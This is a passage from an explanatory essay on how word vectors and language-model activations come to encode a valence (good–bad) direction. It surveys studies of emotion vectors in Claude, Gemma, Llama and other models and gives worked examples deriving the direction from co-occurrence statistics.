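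This is plausible, but the correlations could also have dropped because whitening magnifies the directions in which the vectors hardly vary. These directions may contain mostly noise, which would lower the correlations whether or not the overlaps were meaningful. The match between the angles and people's ratings is better evidence for their conclusion, because it doesn't depend on whitening.

### A direction fitted to thousands of ratings

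Another way to find a valence direction is to start from people's ratings instead of from pairs of opposites. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* does this with GloVe vectors and the Warriner ratings of 13,915 English words. After compressing the vectors, the method fits a linear equation that predicts a word's rating from its vector x:

rating = α + β · x

The fitted β has as many numbers as x, so it is a direction in the same space, the one along which the predicted rating rises fastest. The predictions correlated at 0.73 with people's valence ratings, compared with 0.67 for dominance (how much in control a word makes people feel) and 0.58 for arousal (how excited or calm it makes them feel). The equation for valence used only 18 compressed dimensions, so with nearly 14,000 words it was unlikely to fit the data well by chance.

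The words nearest the positive end of the valence direction included "stunning", "exquisite" and "celebrate". Those nearest the negative end included "criminal", "violent", "disgusting" and "heinous". The direction thus brings together beauty, festivity, crime and moral disgust.

The same study used 58,009 Reddit comments, which raters had labelled with 27 emotions, to fit a direction for each emotion. It removed what all the emotions had in common and measured each direction's cosine similarity with the three from the word ratings. These are some of the results:

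| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Joy | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Amusement | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Relief | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| Sadness | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.30 |
| Fear | −0.44 | 0.29 | −0.44 |
| Anger | −0.45 | 0.26 | −0.35 |

Most of the order is as expected, with love and joy at the top and fear and anger near the bottom. The positions of amusement and relief are odd, since people normally enjoy both. The direction for relief fit the comments poorly (a correlation of 0.12 with the labels). The direction for amusement fit much better, at 0.42, but its nearest words included "lmao" and "hahaha", and people also laugh online at things they despise.

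Dominance was almost redundant with valence, with a correlation of 0.96 across the 27 emotions. Some overlap is unsurprising, since feeling in control is generally pleasant. But Gemma's second component didn't correspond to potency either. So in two quite different kinds of vector, the good–bad dimension was easy to recover, but a separate power dimension was hard to find.

The paper also tested personality traits, using the wording of questionnaire items together with answers from more than 300,000 people. Conscientiousness came out positive and neuroticism negative, but agreeableness had no statistically reliable direction. One likely reason is that the questionnaire measures agreeableness partly through items about sympathy, which mention other people's suffering and so describe a good trait with negative words. The method averages GloVe vectors, and each word has only one, so it can't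 correct for this, just as it can't handle negation.

### How much depends on the choice of words?

The main weakness of the association test and of directions built from opposites is that researchers choose the words that define the axis. If they choose badly, the axis may measure something other than valence. If they try several lists and publish the one that works best, the results will look stronger than they are.

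*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) describes the usual way of finding an axis, subtracting the vectors of contrasting words, as simple but not always successful. Combining this method with human ratings of where words belong on the axis gave much better predictions of qualities such as size, danger and formality. The paper didn't test valence, which may be easier to predict because people have so many words for good and bad.

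One safeguard is to check whether the chosen pairs point in similar directions. If "good" minus "bad" and "great" minus "terrible" do, they probably measure the same thing. Cultural Cartography's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a tutorial for social scientists, shows how to score a pair in this way. The best of its randomly constructed pairs, "vomitous" and "dense", scores below 0.06. Sociologists are still developing such checks, and *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes a new one based on simulated documents. But pairs can all point in the same direction and still measure more than valence, for example if they all mix it with formality.

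Kozlowski and colleagues' study has a subtler version of the problem. Someone listing ten pairs that mean roughly the same as soft–hard might well include "gentle" and "harsh", which are also close to kind and cruel. The directions for soft–hard and kind–cruel would then overlap because of the lists. Comparing the directions with the survey wouldn't reveal this, since the person who made the lists has the same associations as the people surveyed. Some of the agreement between the angles and the ratings could therefore come from the researchers' own sense of which words belong together. Building the directions without words that are clearly positive or negative on their own would help show how much.

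The choice of test words also affects the correlation. According to Kozlowski and Boutyline, the 1958 study chose its words partly because people's ratings of them varied widely on other psychological measures. A high correlation is easier to get with words that have extreme ratings, such as "thief" and "peace", than with words like "shelf".

Several results suggest that the basic finding holds despite these problems. Caliskan and colleagues took all their word lists from earlier psychological studies, so they couldn't have tailored the lists to the vectors. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced their pleasant and unpleasant words with much longer lists from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for other purposes, and again found European-American names more closely associated with pleasant words. It found no clear difference between male and female names using the same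 lists, so the method doesn't produce a difference in every comparison. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) used a program to generate the tests, and crowdworkers judged that most of the resulting associations matched human stereotypes.

The direction fitted to the Warriner ratings best answers the objection about hand-picked words, because it covers thousands of words, ordinary as well as extreme. Its correlation with human valence ratings is still 0.73. However, fitting a direction to people's ratings will always produce the one that best matches those people. The raters were mostly native English speakers, and the respondents in the Gemma survey all lived in the United States. There is strong evidence that word vectors contain a direction corresponding to these people's sense of good and bad, but the strength of the match depends on which words, scales and people researchers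 choose.

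## Does the grouping persist while a model reads and writes?

Researchers have found that good concepts still group with good ones in a model's activations, after the layers have adjusted each vector from the input table to its context. They have mainly studied emotions and the tone of reviews. They also find that the grouping depends more on what a passage means than on which words it contains. They disagree about which layers matter.

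### A direction for sentiment

Tigges and colleagues found the direction in GPT-2 using a few dozen adjectives in made-up film reviews, but it also worked on ordinary web text. They took the 0.1% of tokens that projected furthest towards each end and asked GPT-4 to label them as positive, neutral or negative. Between 78% and 89% of the labels matched the direction, depending on the method used to find it.

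Some of this grouping could carry over from the input table. Tigges and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations on one text with its activations on another. They replaced only the position along the sentiment direction and measured how much the model's prediction of a review's sentiment changed. Directions found using the made-up reviews worked best on real reviews in the middle layers. If the direction only carried over from the input table, we would expect it to work best in the first or last layer.

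The models also stored sentiment at words and punctuation that have none of their own. In the made-up reviews, GPT-2 collected the sentiment of the adjective and the verb at the later word "movie" and used it to predict the verdict. In real reviews, a Pythia model stored sentiment at commas in a similar way. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced its above-chance accuracy by 36%, nearly half as much as removing the direction everywhere. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the sentiment in its activation must come from the text before it.

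### 171 emotions in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, made a much more detailed map in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They looked for a vector for each of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They first had Claude write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion. The prompt forbade the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, as *World Properties without World Models* (2026) notes, so the stories had to convey the feeling through what the character does, says and senses. The researchers then ran the stories back through Claude and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average over all the emotions:

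v(emotion) = average(stories about that emotion) − average(all emotions)

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes the topics and everything else the stories share. Finally, the researchers found the main directions in which Claude's activations vary on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed them from the vectors. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

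Similar emotions had similar vectors. Fear grouped with anxiety, joy with excitement, and sadness with grief. Emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, had negative cosine similarities. The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for 26% of their variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones.

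For 45 of the emotions, the researchers could compare these positions with human ratings from a 1977 study by the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian. The first component correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people rated each emotion, and the second correlated at 0.66 with arousal. Valence is therefore the largest difference among emotions in Claude's activations, just as good–bad was the largest difference among words in Gemma's input table. The 26% is valence's share of the differences among emotions, not its share of Claude's activations as a whole.

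Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this particularly surprising. They expect that a simple text-embedding model might show a similar structure given the same stories, and they treat the result mainly as a check that their vectors represent emotions at all.

### Why joy and sadness point in opposite directions

Joy and sadness have opposed vectors, while "good" and "bad" have similar ones, partly because the emotion vectors come from stories rather than from the emotion words. The words "good" and "bad" fit the same slots in a sentence, but a story about a joyful person describes different actions and sensations from a story about a sad one.

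The other reason is the subtraction. Suppose the stories about four emotions have the invented average activations below. The first number represents what all the stories share, the second represents valence, and the third represents arousal. The mean of the four activations is (5, 0, 0).

| Emotion | Average activation | After subtracting the mean | Cosine with joy before | Cosine with joy after |
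|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | (5, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| calm | (5, 2, −1) | (0, 2, −1) | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| anger | (5, −2, 1) | (0, −2, 1) | 0.73 | −0.6 |
| sadness | (5, −2, −1) | (0, −2, −1) | 0.67 | −1 |

Before the subtraction, the vectors for joy and sadness have a cosine of 0.67, because most of each vector consists of what the stories have in common. Afterwards, they point in exactly opposite directions. Calm is still the closest to joy and sadness the furthest away. Subtracting the average of "good" and "bad" from each would also make those two point in opposite directions.

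Some negative cosines are inevitable after this step. The vectors now add up to zero, so if they all have the same length, the average cosine over all pairs of n vectors must be −1/(n − 1). That is −1/3 for the four emotions in the table and about −0.006 for 171. A negative cosine therefore means only that two emotions differ more than emotions usually do. The evidence for valence is which pairs are negative, and in Claude these include the pairs that people would call opposites.

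### Following the meaning

The vectors respond to implied emotions, not only to emotional vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, including one from a user whose dog had died that morning and one from a user who could hear someone breaking in. The vector for the intended emotion responded strongly to each.

A stricter test changes only one digit in a user's message. The user says they feel great, reports taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. The early layers showed no clear systematic difference between the two versions. In the later layers, the projection on the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous dose, especially at the last token before Claude's reply. The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector was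 tracking the danger of the situation rather than the feeling the user expressed.

Models also handle negation correctly by the later layers, which fixed word vectors do badly. When a user wrote about feeling or not feeling some emotion, the early layers gave similar values at the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, the value for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. It didn't become strongly negative, which makes sense because someone who isn't happy need not be sad. In GPT-2, the word "fail" in "You never fail" did cross to the positive side, but never failing is good.

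A mood can also carry over into later text. In another pair of messages, a user writes that a ten-year marriage has been going either really badly or really well lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. While Claude processed the party description, its early layers hardly differed between the two messages, but its late layers still differed along the "happy" vector. This difference was very pronounced just before the reply.

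The activations at that point also predict what Claude writes. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotional tone from the user's own, such as an excited announcement of a reckless investment. The emotion values at the last token before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the average values over the first 20 tokens of the reply. For the values at the end of the user's message, the correlation was only 0.59. (Adding some of these vectors also changes which activities Claude says it prefers, which matters for the later question of intent.)

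However, the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text rather than recording a lasting mood. If one friend in a text is calm and another is anxious, the vector for each friend's emotion becomes active again when the text returns to that friend. The researchers also tried to train a classifier that would detect a speaker's underlying emotion at every token. It did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, so they didn't trust it.

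In dialogues, researchers found two sets of emotion vectors in Claude, one for whoever is speaking and one for the other party. Each emotion's two vectors are nearly at right angles, but the similarities among emotions follow much the same pattern in both sets. Claude therefore groups good emotions with good ones at least twice, along different directions, and a single valence direction is unlikely to capture all of the grouping.

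### Does it matter who writes the stories?

Claude wrote the stories that the researchers used to study Claude. If Claude has stock ways of writing about happy people, the vectors may partly reflect those habits rather than happiness in general. Two later studies used different models to write and to read.

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two small post-trained models: Apertus-8B, whose training data is public, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then read both models' stories. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings that the first two components reached at any layer.

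| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence results barely depend on which model wrote the stories. Arousal shows up much better with Gemma's stories, whichever model reads them, so the difference probably lies in the stories. Picking the best of 30 or 40 layers somewhat inflates all these figures. They also use a different set of human ratings from the one used for Claude's 0.81.

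*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed Anthropic's procedure more closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new set of 205,200 stories, which Hollowell ran through Gemma 2 27B, a base model. In a sample of 300 stories, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion and none used its name. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.72 with the pleasantness ratings. This correlation is lower than Claude's, but with only 45 emotions the margin of error spans 0.54 to 0.85, so the two models may not differ.

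The correlation with arousal was 0.67, almost the same as Claude's. But it disappeared from the second component when Hollowell analysed the 45 rated emotions on their own, and it was unstable in the first half of the model, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. Valence passed the same checks, which fits the earlier finding that good–bad is the easiest of the psychologists' dimensions to recover from word vectors.

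Hollowell also tested how much of the pattern was present before Gemma's layers processed the text. Averaging the model's fixed input vectors for the tokens in the stories gave a first component that correlated at 0.48 with valence, or pleasantness. The stories never name the emotion, but their vocabulary partly indicates it. This supports the view of Sofroniew and colleagues that a simpler method would find similar structure. The layers then raise the correlation for valence from 0.48 to 0.72 and for arousal from 0.18 to 0.67, so they add much more to arousal than to valence.

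### The ups and downs of a story

These studies average over whole stories, but the mood changes as a story goes along. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small post-trained model from Meta, to follow the mood sentence by sentence. Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

After each sentence of a story, the model rated from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds a group of frightened creatures trapped further down, and rescues them. The happiness rating dropped when the hero fell, and the sadness rating rose when the creatures appeared. At the end, happiness rose and sadness fell.

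The model might work out the ratings only when someone asks for them, so the researchers also recorded its activations at the end of each sentence without asking anything. They then fitted linear probes to predict the ratings from these activations. On new stories, the predictions were typically off by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations therefore contain information about the story's emotional course even when nobody has mentioned emotions.

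The researchers compressed the data to two dimensions to draw this course as a path. The path for the story about the creatures starts in a positive region, moves to a negative one and returns. They also measured the distances between the six emotions on this map. The distances from the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those from Russell and Mehrabian's human data and 0.92 with those from the activations. These correlations are less impressive than they look because six emotions give only 15 distances, and a control set of six arbitrary concepts, which should have no natural arrangement, still gave a correlation of 0.71 between ratings and activations.

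Steering provides better evidence that the arrangement matters. When Bigelow and colleagues steered the model towards sadness, its anger ratings rose and its happiness ratings fell. These side effects correlated with distances on the map, with a coefficient of 0.65. Steering activations in the middle of a story therefore has side effects like those of moving "winter" in Gemma's input table. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a short account of the work for general readers, says the map resembles human emotions because people wrote the training text.

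### Which layers?

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Negative Before Positive* that models process good and bad outcomes at different depths. The study uses 100 sets of three messages, each with a good, a bad and a neutral version. In one set, the user has been accepted into a dream PhD programme, been rejected from it, or received an email about it. Venkatesh ran each model on the neutral message and replaced its activations, one layer at a time, with those from the good or bad version. Venkatesh then measured how much this changed the likelihood of the reply beginning with a warm word such as "congratulations" relative to a flat or sorry one such as "noted".

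In three small models from Meta and Alibaba, patching in good news had its largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the layers, while the effect of patching in bad news peaked earlier, at 14% to 27%. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" are distinctive enough for a model to detect early, while good news takes more context to interpret.

The study shows fairly convincingly that the models respond to more than the topic. In 69% to 85% of the sets, depending on the model, the good version moved the reply towards the warm words and the bad version moved it away from them. A model that responded only to the mention of a PhD programme would have reacted the same way to both. But a model could still be responding to the single words "accepted" and "rejected", which is much simpler than judging a dose of Tylenol.

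The claim about depth is less secure. Most words on the negative list, such as "okay", "fine" and "received", are neutral, so the score measures warmth as much as valence. The peak layer for bad news may also be wrong. Bad news should lower the score, so its peak should be the layer with the largest drop, but the paper defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in score. If the calculation kept the minus signs, it would have picked the layers where bad news had the least effect, which could well be the early ones.

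An informal pilot also found a difference between positive and negative, but in other parts of the model. Camporese, in *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, added a valence direction to Qwen3-8B at different layers, using just four prompts. Steering the text towards the positive worked well only at layers 12 to 16 of 36 and backfired at late layers. Steering it towards the negative worked from layer 8 to layer 20.

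The studies of emotion vectors don't agree about depth either:

| Model | Where the first component matches human valence ratings |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | moderately from the start; best from about layer 27 until near the end |
| Apertus-8B (32 layers) | hardly at all until layer 18; well from layer 21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) | best at layers 13 to 16; with Apertus's stories, almost nowhere from layer 18 on |

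Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, which is the first component's correlation with valence. This correlation can collapse at a layer where the emotions differ more in some other way than in valence, even if the model still represents valence just as well. Van der Ben and colleagues think Gemma-4-E4B keeps its information about valence, because the overall arrangement of its emotion vectors hardly changed at the layers where the correlation collapsed.

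Steering and patching measure where a change affects the output, which depends on what later layers do with that change. In Llama, Bigelow and colleagues found that steering a single layer along a probe's direction had little effect because later layers counteracted it, so they had to steer seven layers at once. A layer where steering fails may still represent valence. For now, any claim that good or bad is represented at a particular place in a network holds only for the model and method used to test it.

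## How can patterns in human writing produce a good–bad direction?

Favourable and unfavourable words tend to appear near different words in ordinary text. A program that only counts which words appear near each other can therefore recover much of the distinction between them, even though nobody has labelled the words good or bad. The mathematics of word vectors shows how these counts can produce a direction, although researchers have worked out the details for subjects other than valence.

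### Good and bad company

People tend to join two adjectives with "and" when both are favourable or both unfavourable, and with "but" when they differ. A tax proposal can be "simple and well-received" or "simplistic but well-received", while "simplistic and well-received" sounds wrong. *Predicting the semantic orientation of adjectives* (Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown, 1997) used this habit to sort adjectives into favourable and unfavourable groups. The researchers collected pairs of joined adjectives from a large body of text and fitted a statistical model to predict whether the two adjectives in a pair were alike or opposite in this respect. The model was right 82% of the time when it classified each conjunction on its own.

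A second program then divided all the adjectives into two groups so that most links within a group were "same" and most links between the groups were "different". *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (Turney, 2002) reports that the method classified 78% to 92% of adjectives correctly, depending on how much training data it had. The program didn't label the groups, so Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown chose the one whose words were more frequent as the good group, because people use favourable adjectives more often.

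Turney's own method needs no grammar beyond picking out suitable phrases. It scores a phrase by whether it appears more often near "excellent" or near "poor", two words that often label the ends of a five-star scale:

score(phrase) = PMI(phrase, "excellent") − PMI(phrase, "poor")

PMI is the co-occurrence measure used earlier for opposites. Turney estimated it from AltaVista, a search engine that then covered about 350 million English pages and could find pages where two expressions appeared within ten words of each other. The phrase's own frequency cancels in the subtraction, so four page counts are enough. Suppose "excellent" appears on two million pages and "poor" on one million, and that a phrase appears near "excellent" on 400 pages and near "poor" on 100. The phrase appears near "excellent" on four times as many pages as near "poor", but "excellent" is itself twice as common as "poor",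 so the ratio is 4/2 = 2 and the score is log₂ 2 = 1.

Turney applied this to 410 customer reviews from the website Epinions, excluding the site's own pages from the searches. For each review, he averaged the scores of the two-word phrases containing an adjective or adverb, about 26 per review, and predicted a recommendation if the average was positive. Always guessing "recommended" would have been right for 59% of the reviews.

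| Subject | Reviews | Accuracy | Correlation with the reviewer's stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 75 | 84% | 0.46 |
| Banks | 120 | 80% | 0.62 |
| Travel destinations | 95 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Films | 120 | 66% | 0.36 |
| All | 410 | 74% | 0.52 |

This is a respectable result for a method that starts from two words and a search engine. Its results for films were weak. One five-star review of *The Matrix* praised a villain for seeming "even more evil", but the method gave "more evil" a score of −4.4. Turney points out that a good film can have an evil character, whereas a car with good parts is usually a good car. Co-occurrence reflects whether the things a text mentions are good or bad, which can differ from the writer's verdict.

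*Measuring Praise and Criticism* later extended the method to single words, replacing "excellent" and "poor" with a set of positive reference words and a set of negative ones.

Even words that express no judgement can appear mostly in good or mostly in bad contexts, a tendency that linguists call semantic prosody. The standard example is "cause". Its dictionary meaning is neutral, but people mostly write about things causing damage, trouble or pain, and seldom about things causing happiness. Turney's scores contain similar cases. In one unfavourable review of a bank, "unethical practices" scored −8.5 and "low funds" −6.8, but "old man" also scored −2.6, and "direct deposits", which are just a way of paying money into an account, scored highest at 5.8. A model that learns from the same kind of text will also tend to give a neutral word some of the valence of the words around it.

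The word "good" helps to link different kinds of goodness because English uses it for a brave act, a sharp knife, a tasty meal and a correct answer. A single word vector represents all these senses. The ratio of another word's co-occurrence with "good" to the rate expected by chance is the average of its ratios for the separate senses, weighted by how often people use each sense. If half the uses of "good" were moral and half were about workmanship, and "honest" appeared three times as often as chance near the moral uses and exactly at chance near the others, its overall ratio would be (3 + 1)/2 = 2. "Sturdy" could have the same ratio with the two figures reversed. Both words would then appear near "good" twice as often as chance, even if nobody wrote "honest" and "sturdy" in the same sentence.

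### How training turns counts into vectors

Written out in full, the PMI of two words x and y is

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

where P(x, y) is the probability of finding the two near each other, and P(x) P(y) is what that probability would be if they occurred independently.

Levy and Goldberg (2014) proved in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that a popular version of word2vec's training optimizes for this quantity without ever computing it. In that version, each word has one vector for when it is the focus word (w) and another for when it is a neighbour (c). For each real pair of neighbouring words in the text, the program also makes k fake pairs by combining the focus word with random words. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product w · c (the top half of the cosine formula) is high for real pairs and low for fake ones.

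The best value for any pair depends only on how often it turns up as real and how often as fake. Suppose a certain pair occurs 30 times in the text and 10 times among the fakes. When the program meets this pair, the odds that it is real are 3 to 1. The program treats w · c as the logarithm of those odds, so the best dot product is log 3. In general, the number of fakes is k times the number of meetings that chance alone would produce, which gives

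w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Turney's score then turns out to be a projection. The difference between a word's PMI with "excellent" and its PMI with "poor" is

w · c(excellent) − w · c(poor) = w · [c(excellent) − c(poor)]

because the two log k terms cancel. The expression in square brackets is a direction in the space, and the score is the word's position along it, apart from a constant factor for the direction's length. So if word2vec reached its ideal solution, the counts that Turney took from a search engine would correspond to a valence direction built by subtraction.

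The equation describes the best possible result of training, which real vectors are too short to reach. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so a table of PMI values for all pairs would have about 36 billion entries. Two sets of vectors, with 500 numbers per vector, contain only about 190 million numbers. Training therefore has to approximate the large table by the product of two much narrower ones, which is called matrix factorisation. Training also gives more weight to frequent pairs. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments, word2vec ended between 6% and 39% away from the best possible value of its training objective, depending on the settings.

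The vectors have too little room to record each pair separately, so they have to encode patterns shared by many pairs. A result about eigenvectors specifies which patterns. An eigenvector of a table (a matrix) is a list of numbers, here one per word. Multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. A pattern with a large eigenvalue accounts for much of the table.

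Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply this to a close relative of PMI. If r is the ratio of a pair's actual co-occurrence to chance, the entry for the pair is

M = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

This is 0 when two words co-occur exactly as often as chance would have it. For moderate values it is almost the same as PMI: a ratio of 1.5 gives 0.4, while the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. But two words that never co-occur get −2, where their PMI would be minus infinity. Training amounts approximately to factorising this table, and the position of word i along the vectors' axis number μ is

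W(i, μ) = Φ(i, μ) √|λ(μ)|

Here λ(μ) is the eigenvalue with the μ-th largest absolute value, and Φ(i, μ) is word i's entry in the corresponding eigenvector. The first axis of the vectors therefore represents the strongest pattern in the text's co-occurrences, the second axis the next strongest, and so on through the last axis.

The formula comes from Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They solved a simplified version of word2vec's training and found in experiments that it behaved much like the original. The simplified model learns these patterns one at a time.

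### A direction from four unlabelled words

The smallest useful case has two good words, "joy" and "gift", and two bad ones, "grief" and "theft". Suppose all four are equally frequent, that words of the same valence co-occur 1.5 times as often as chance, and that words of opposite valence co-occur half as often as chance. (Each word also appears near other uses of itself, at the same-valence rate.) The formula converts 1.5 to 0.4 and 0.5 to −0.667:

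| | joy | gift | grief | theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.667 | −0.667 |
| gift | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.667 | −0.667 |
| grief | −0.667 | −0.667 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| theft | −0.667 | −0.667 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Now try the pattern (½, ½, −½, −½), which has length 1. Multiplying the first row by it gives

0.4×½ + 0.4×½ + 0.667×½ + 0.667×½ = 1.067

which is 2.133 times the ½ that we started with. The second row gives the same result and the other two give −1.067, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.133. The only other pattern with an eigenvalue different from zero is (½, ½, ½, ½), at −0.533, and it treats all four words alike.

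On the first axis, each word's position is its number in the eigenvector times √2.133 ≈ 1.46. "Joy" and "gift" are at +0.73, and "grief" and "theft" are at −0.73. The axis is a valence direction, although the only input was how often the words appeared together, with no labels marking them as good or bad.

The calculation doesn't determine which end is good, because reversing all the signs gives an equally correct eigenvector, with the bad words at +0.73. Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown had a similar problem and used word frequency to label their two groups. People who study a model look at the words at each end to find out which end is good.

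### Words that rarely meet

The four-word case relies on good words appearing near each other, but many good words rarely do. For example, few sentences mention both a vaccine and a sonnet. If the direction depended on every pair of good words appearing together, these gaps would split it into separate directions.

Karkada and colleagues examined a similar problem with the names of the months. In English Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the eigenvectors of a table of co-occurrence statistics with this pattern place the months in a circle, in calendar order. The researchers then removed the evidence that seemed to produce the circle by setting every month–month entry in the table to the value expected by chance and leaving the rest unchanged, although they describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur.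 Vectors of 1,000 numbers, built from the altered table for 25,000 words, still arranged the months in a circle. The researchers left "May" out of their plot because its other meaning distorts its position.

The circle remains because many other words carry information about the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The season acts as a hidden variable that affects how often thousands of words appear together, even though it is never written in the text as a number. "December" and "January" end up close because they appear with "ski" and other seasonal words at similar rates, even if they never appear with each other.

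To check this explanation, the researchers built vectors from the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal helper words, again with the month–month entries set to chance. The months came out in the right order. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months did not come out in order, because numbers have no season. Adding more helper words improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words worked better than random ones.

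This effect depends on compression. If each vector had as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, the vectors could reproduce the altered table exactly, including the missing links between months. Shorter vectors can capture only the strongest patterns, and a pattern shared by thousands of words outweighs the 144 entries that link the months to one another.

A larger version of the four-word case shows how this might work for valence. With 200 good words and 200 bad ones at the same co-occurrence rates as before, each word still lands at +0.73 or −0.73, but the top eigenvalue grows with the number of words, from 2.133 to 213.3. Setting all the entries among six good and six bad words to chance then moves those twelve only from ±0.73 to about ±0.71, and barely moves the other 388. The twelve stay near their original positions because their co-occurr
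ence rates with the other 388 words are unchanged.

Karkada and colleagues showed the link between co-occurrence and geometry for months, years and places, and ran the removal test on months. They did not study valence, so extending their explanation to good and bad is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because Turney could score phrases about banks, cars and beaches using only their co-occurrence with "excellent" and "poor". Far more words have some valence than are tied to a season, which should make the pattern stronger. But valence is also mixed up with subject matter in a way that seasons may not be. For example, "cure" and "disease" have opposite valences but appear together because both belong to medicine.

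### Valence as one hidden attribute among many

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer model for good and bad, designed to explain why word vectors support analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. In this model, each word is a list of hidden attributes with two possible values, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal, and each attribute independently affects which words it appears with. In the simplest version, two words with the same value of attribute k co-occur 1 + s(k) times as often as they otherwise would, and two words with different values co-occur 1 − s(k) times as often. The effects of all the attributes multiply. The four-word case above is this model with a single attribute, valence, and s = 0.5.

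A second attribute shows how "good" and "bad" can be close together and still lie at opposite ends of a valence direction. Suppose that "good" and "bad" share an attribute that separates words of judgement from names of things such as "puppy" and "plague", with an invented strength of s = 0.8. The co-occurrence ratios are then:

| Pair | Same kind of word | Same valence | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
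|---|---|---|---|
| good, bad | yes | no | 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 |
| good, puppy | no | yes | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 |
| good, plague | no | no | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

PMI is a logarithm, so it turns these products into sums, and each attribute gets an axis of its own. On an axis with strength s, each word's position is plus or minus the square root of ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]. That is 1.05 for the kind of word and 0.74 for valence. Leaving out a third axis on which all four words have the same value, the vectors are:

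| Word | Kind of word | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| bad | 1.05 | −0.74 |
| puppy | −1.05 | 0.74 |
| plague | −1.05 | −0.74 |

The cosine similarity of "good" is 0.33 with "bad" and −0.33 with "puppy", so the nearest neighbour of "good" is its opposite. The valence axis still sorts all four words correctly. These vectors are arranged much like the ones invented earlier to illustrate the nearness of opposites, but they follow from co-occurrence rates. They also form an exact analogy: good − bad + plague = puppy.

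Opposites can co-occur often even if, as in the model, opposite valence on its own makes words co-occur less. In real text, "good" and "bad" share sentences about ten times as often as chance. Words this similar share many attributes, and the effects multiply. Five shared attributes of strength 0.8 would raise co-occurrence to 1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9 times chance, and opposite valence would halve that to about 9.4 times.

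This explanation is incomplete because people also deliberately put opposites together to contrast them, and the model doesn't account for that. A result from Korchinski and colleagues suggests that such contrasts do little harm to the direction. They took all pairs of words that differ only in one particular attribute, as perfect opposites do, and set their PMI to zero. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words, and this changes only 256 of the table's 65,536 entries. They proved that in a large vocabulary the change has a negligible effect on the vectors, provided that no two attributes are equally strong. In simulations, the analogies still held after the change. Unusually frequent contrasts between opposites alter the same few entries, so the proof should cover them too, as long as the contrasts aren't extremely strong.

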